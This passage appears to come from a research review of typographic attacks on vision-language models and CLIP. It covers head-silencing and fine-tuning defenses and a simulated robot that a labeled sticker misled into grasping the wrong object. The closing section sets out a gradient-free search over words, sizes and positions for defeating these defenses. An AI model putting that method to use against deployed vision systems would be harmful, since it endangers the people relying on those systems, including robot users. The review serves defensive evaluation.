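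The most likely explanation for the small gains is that the patch tokens still contain the letters and the language model can use them. Using the top-left token to identify heads may also have selected the wrong ones, and zeroing whole outputs may have removed useful information along with the text. None of these explanations has been tested.

Silencing the selected heads in InternVL3.5 8B changed the number of correct answers by at most three on each set of attacks, even though InternVL3.5's dictionaries contain clear text features, including one that responds to typewriter keys and engraved bottles. Liu and colleagues suggest that the adapter may be responsible, and elsewhere point to the model's higher robustness without a defense. The second explanation doesn't fit their scores, since Qwen3-VL 8B is more robust than any of the InternVL models and gained more from the defense. The selection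 of heads was also unstable, with two training runs sharing only a quarter of the heads that either run had picked in the deepest selected layer.

Fine-tuning seems far more effective than silencing heads. Waseda and colleagues raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on object questions under attack from 72.4% to 98.7%, with no loss on clean text questions. Part of this gain may come from the model learning to rule out any option that appears in the picture, since the printed word is always a wrong option. The trained model's higher score on hard attacks (99.4%) than on clean images (98.1%) is consistent with this explanation. A model that had learned this rule might reject "apple" for an apple correctly labeled "apple".

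The shortcut can't explain all of the improvement, because Qwen3-VL also improved when it had to name objects without a list of options. Its score on that task, where the benchmark subtracts points for answers close to the attack word, rose from 29.4 to 52.8. Balancing object and text questions in training also matters. When the group trained LLaVA-1.5 7B only on object questions, its score on clean text questions fell from 49.5% to 30.3%.

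### A robot that picks up the label

Some systems, such as the skin-lesion classifier, use CLIP's similarity scores directly to make decisions, so defending the class token changes those scores.

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, attacked a system of this kind in a simulated home. The robot had to find an object named by the user, pick it up and carry it to a given place. Its original software relied on a detector that they describe as not susceptible to written text, so they added a frozen CLIP encoder to represent robots that use one. The modified robot works as follows:

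1. The detector draws a box around each object it finds.
2. CLIP computes the cosine between the picture inside each box and the user's request.
3. If the highest cosine exceeds 0.28, the robot labels that object as its goal and stores the label in a 3D map.
4. The robot goes to the stored position and picks up the object.

The attack was a sticker with the goal object's name on it, placed on a surface closer to the robot's starting point than the real object. Without an attack, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 tasks and failed only at the final placement in another 49. Iranmanesh and Liu limited the test to these 59 tasks so they could attribute any new error to the sticker.

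The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 tasks (67.8%). In 37 cases it took the sticker, and in the other three it took a knife in front of the sticker. It delivered the wrong item to the destination in seven tasks. In the 19 failed attacks, the sticker never scored above 0.28, which Iranmanesh and Liu attribute to viewing angle, obstruction and poor framing.

As an estimate for similar tasks, the result has a margin of error of about ±12 points. The sticker's position also favored the attack, and the study reports no comparison with a blank sticker. The result shows how misreading text can lead a robot to take the wrong physical action, but not how often deployed robots would make such errors.

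Iranmanesh and Liu discuss Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify but did not run either. Both should apply, since the robot compares a CLIP image embedding with a text embedding. But researchers have mostly tested these defenses on choosing the best label from a list, while this robot uses a fixed threshold. Real goal objects had cosine similarities of only 0.28 to 0.30, and other objects had 0.17 to 0.25. A defense that lowered every score by 0.03 wouldn't change a ranking, but it would leave the robot unable to recognize any goal, so the operator would have to set a new threshold.

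Iranmanesh and Liu argue that a better encoder is not enough, because the map preserves a single mistake for the rest of the task. They propose three safeguards, also untested: confirming a label from several viewpoints, treating objects with printed text as suspicious, and rerunning the classifier just before grasping. The last would probably fail with an undefended encoder, because the sticker was still in view when the robot reached for the object, so CLIP would read the same word again. A second check and a defended encoder would work better together than either alone.

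### Text outside the tested forms

The heads respond similarly to real words and scrambled glyphs, which suggests that changing the word or font won't evade a defense that silences these heads. Liu and colleagues say their evaluation doesn't cover handwriting, extreme warping or very low contrast. This is too cautious about handwriting, since three of their test sets contain handwritten notes. But these are mostly short words on sticky notes, and cursive or messy writing may behave differently. Liu and colleagues also did not test on SCAM, the larger collection of handwritten attacks by Westerhoff and colleagues, which includes phrases such as "no left turn".

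Warped or faint text can mislead CLIP only if the encoder can still read it and the information reaches the output through attention heads that the defense leaves on. How much warped or faint text meets both conditions is unknown. Faint text is a particular concern for the gated defense because it may not trigger the gate.

Resolution can also determine which text a model reads. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial LVLMs on 300 images in which sharply outlined text lay over softly shaded text. People could read both. At 512×512 pixels, most of the models read the outlined text about as well as people did but almost never read all of the shaded text. At 64×64 pixels, the outlined text was illegible and the models read the shaded text accurately. The study did not test attacks, but it suggests that a safety check at one resolution could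 miss words that another part of the system reads after shrinking the image.

Defenses that edit the image have a similar weakness. Lu and colleagues use an LVLM and a text detector to locate writing that could influence the answer, then replace it with unrelated words. If the system can't locate the text reliably, it keeps the original answer, so writing that the detector misses can still influence the answer.

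LVLMs also face attacks longer than a wrong label. *VisualJevBench* (2026), a benchmark of 800 images and 3,200 questions, includes attacks that put misleading statements, questions and fake conversations inside the picture. RIO-Bench's attacks on object questions use only object names, so the gains there are little evidence of how well a defense works against written instructions.

### Searching for an attack without gradients

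An adaptive evaluation tests a defense against an attacker who knows how it works and designs the attack to defeat it. Hufe and colleagues argue that this is infeasible for typographic attacks because they are not differentiable. An attacker can't follow a gradient to turn "pizza" into "iPod" through small improvements, but can try many words, sizes and positions and keep the combination that works best.

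Testing 100 words at 16 positions in three sizes requires 4,800 images for one photograph, about as many as Dyslexify needs to test a single candidate head on its 5% sample. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) tested LVLMs with text in each cell of a 4×4 grid. The black-box attacks in *VisualJevBench* search over text format, font, size, color and placement without needing access to the model's internals.

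Testing each photograph with one fixed word therefore probably overstates how well a defense would hold up. After Liu and colleagues silenced heads with their July method, the written word still misled the model on 17.4% of RTA-100 images. If ten different attempts on the same object were independent and each had that chance of success, at least one would succeed about 85% of the time. The true figure would be lower because real attempts aren't independent: some objects are easy to recognize whatever the note says. Hufe and colleagues have released their defended models, so anyone can run this search on them.
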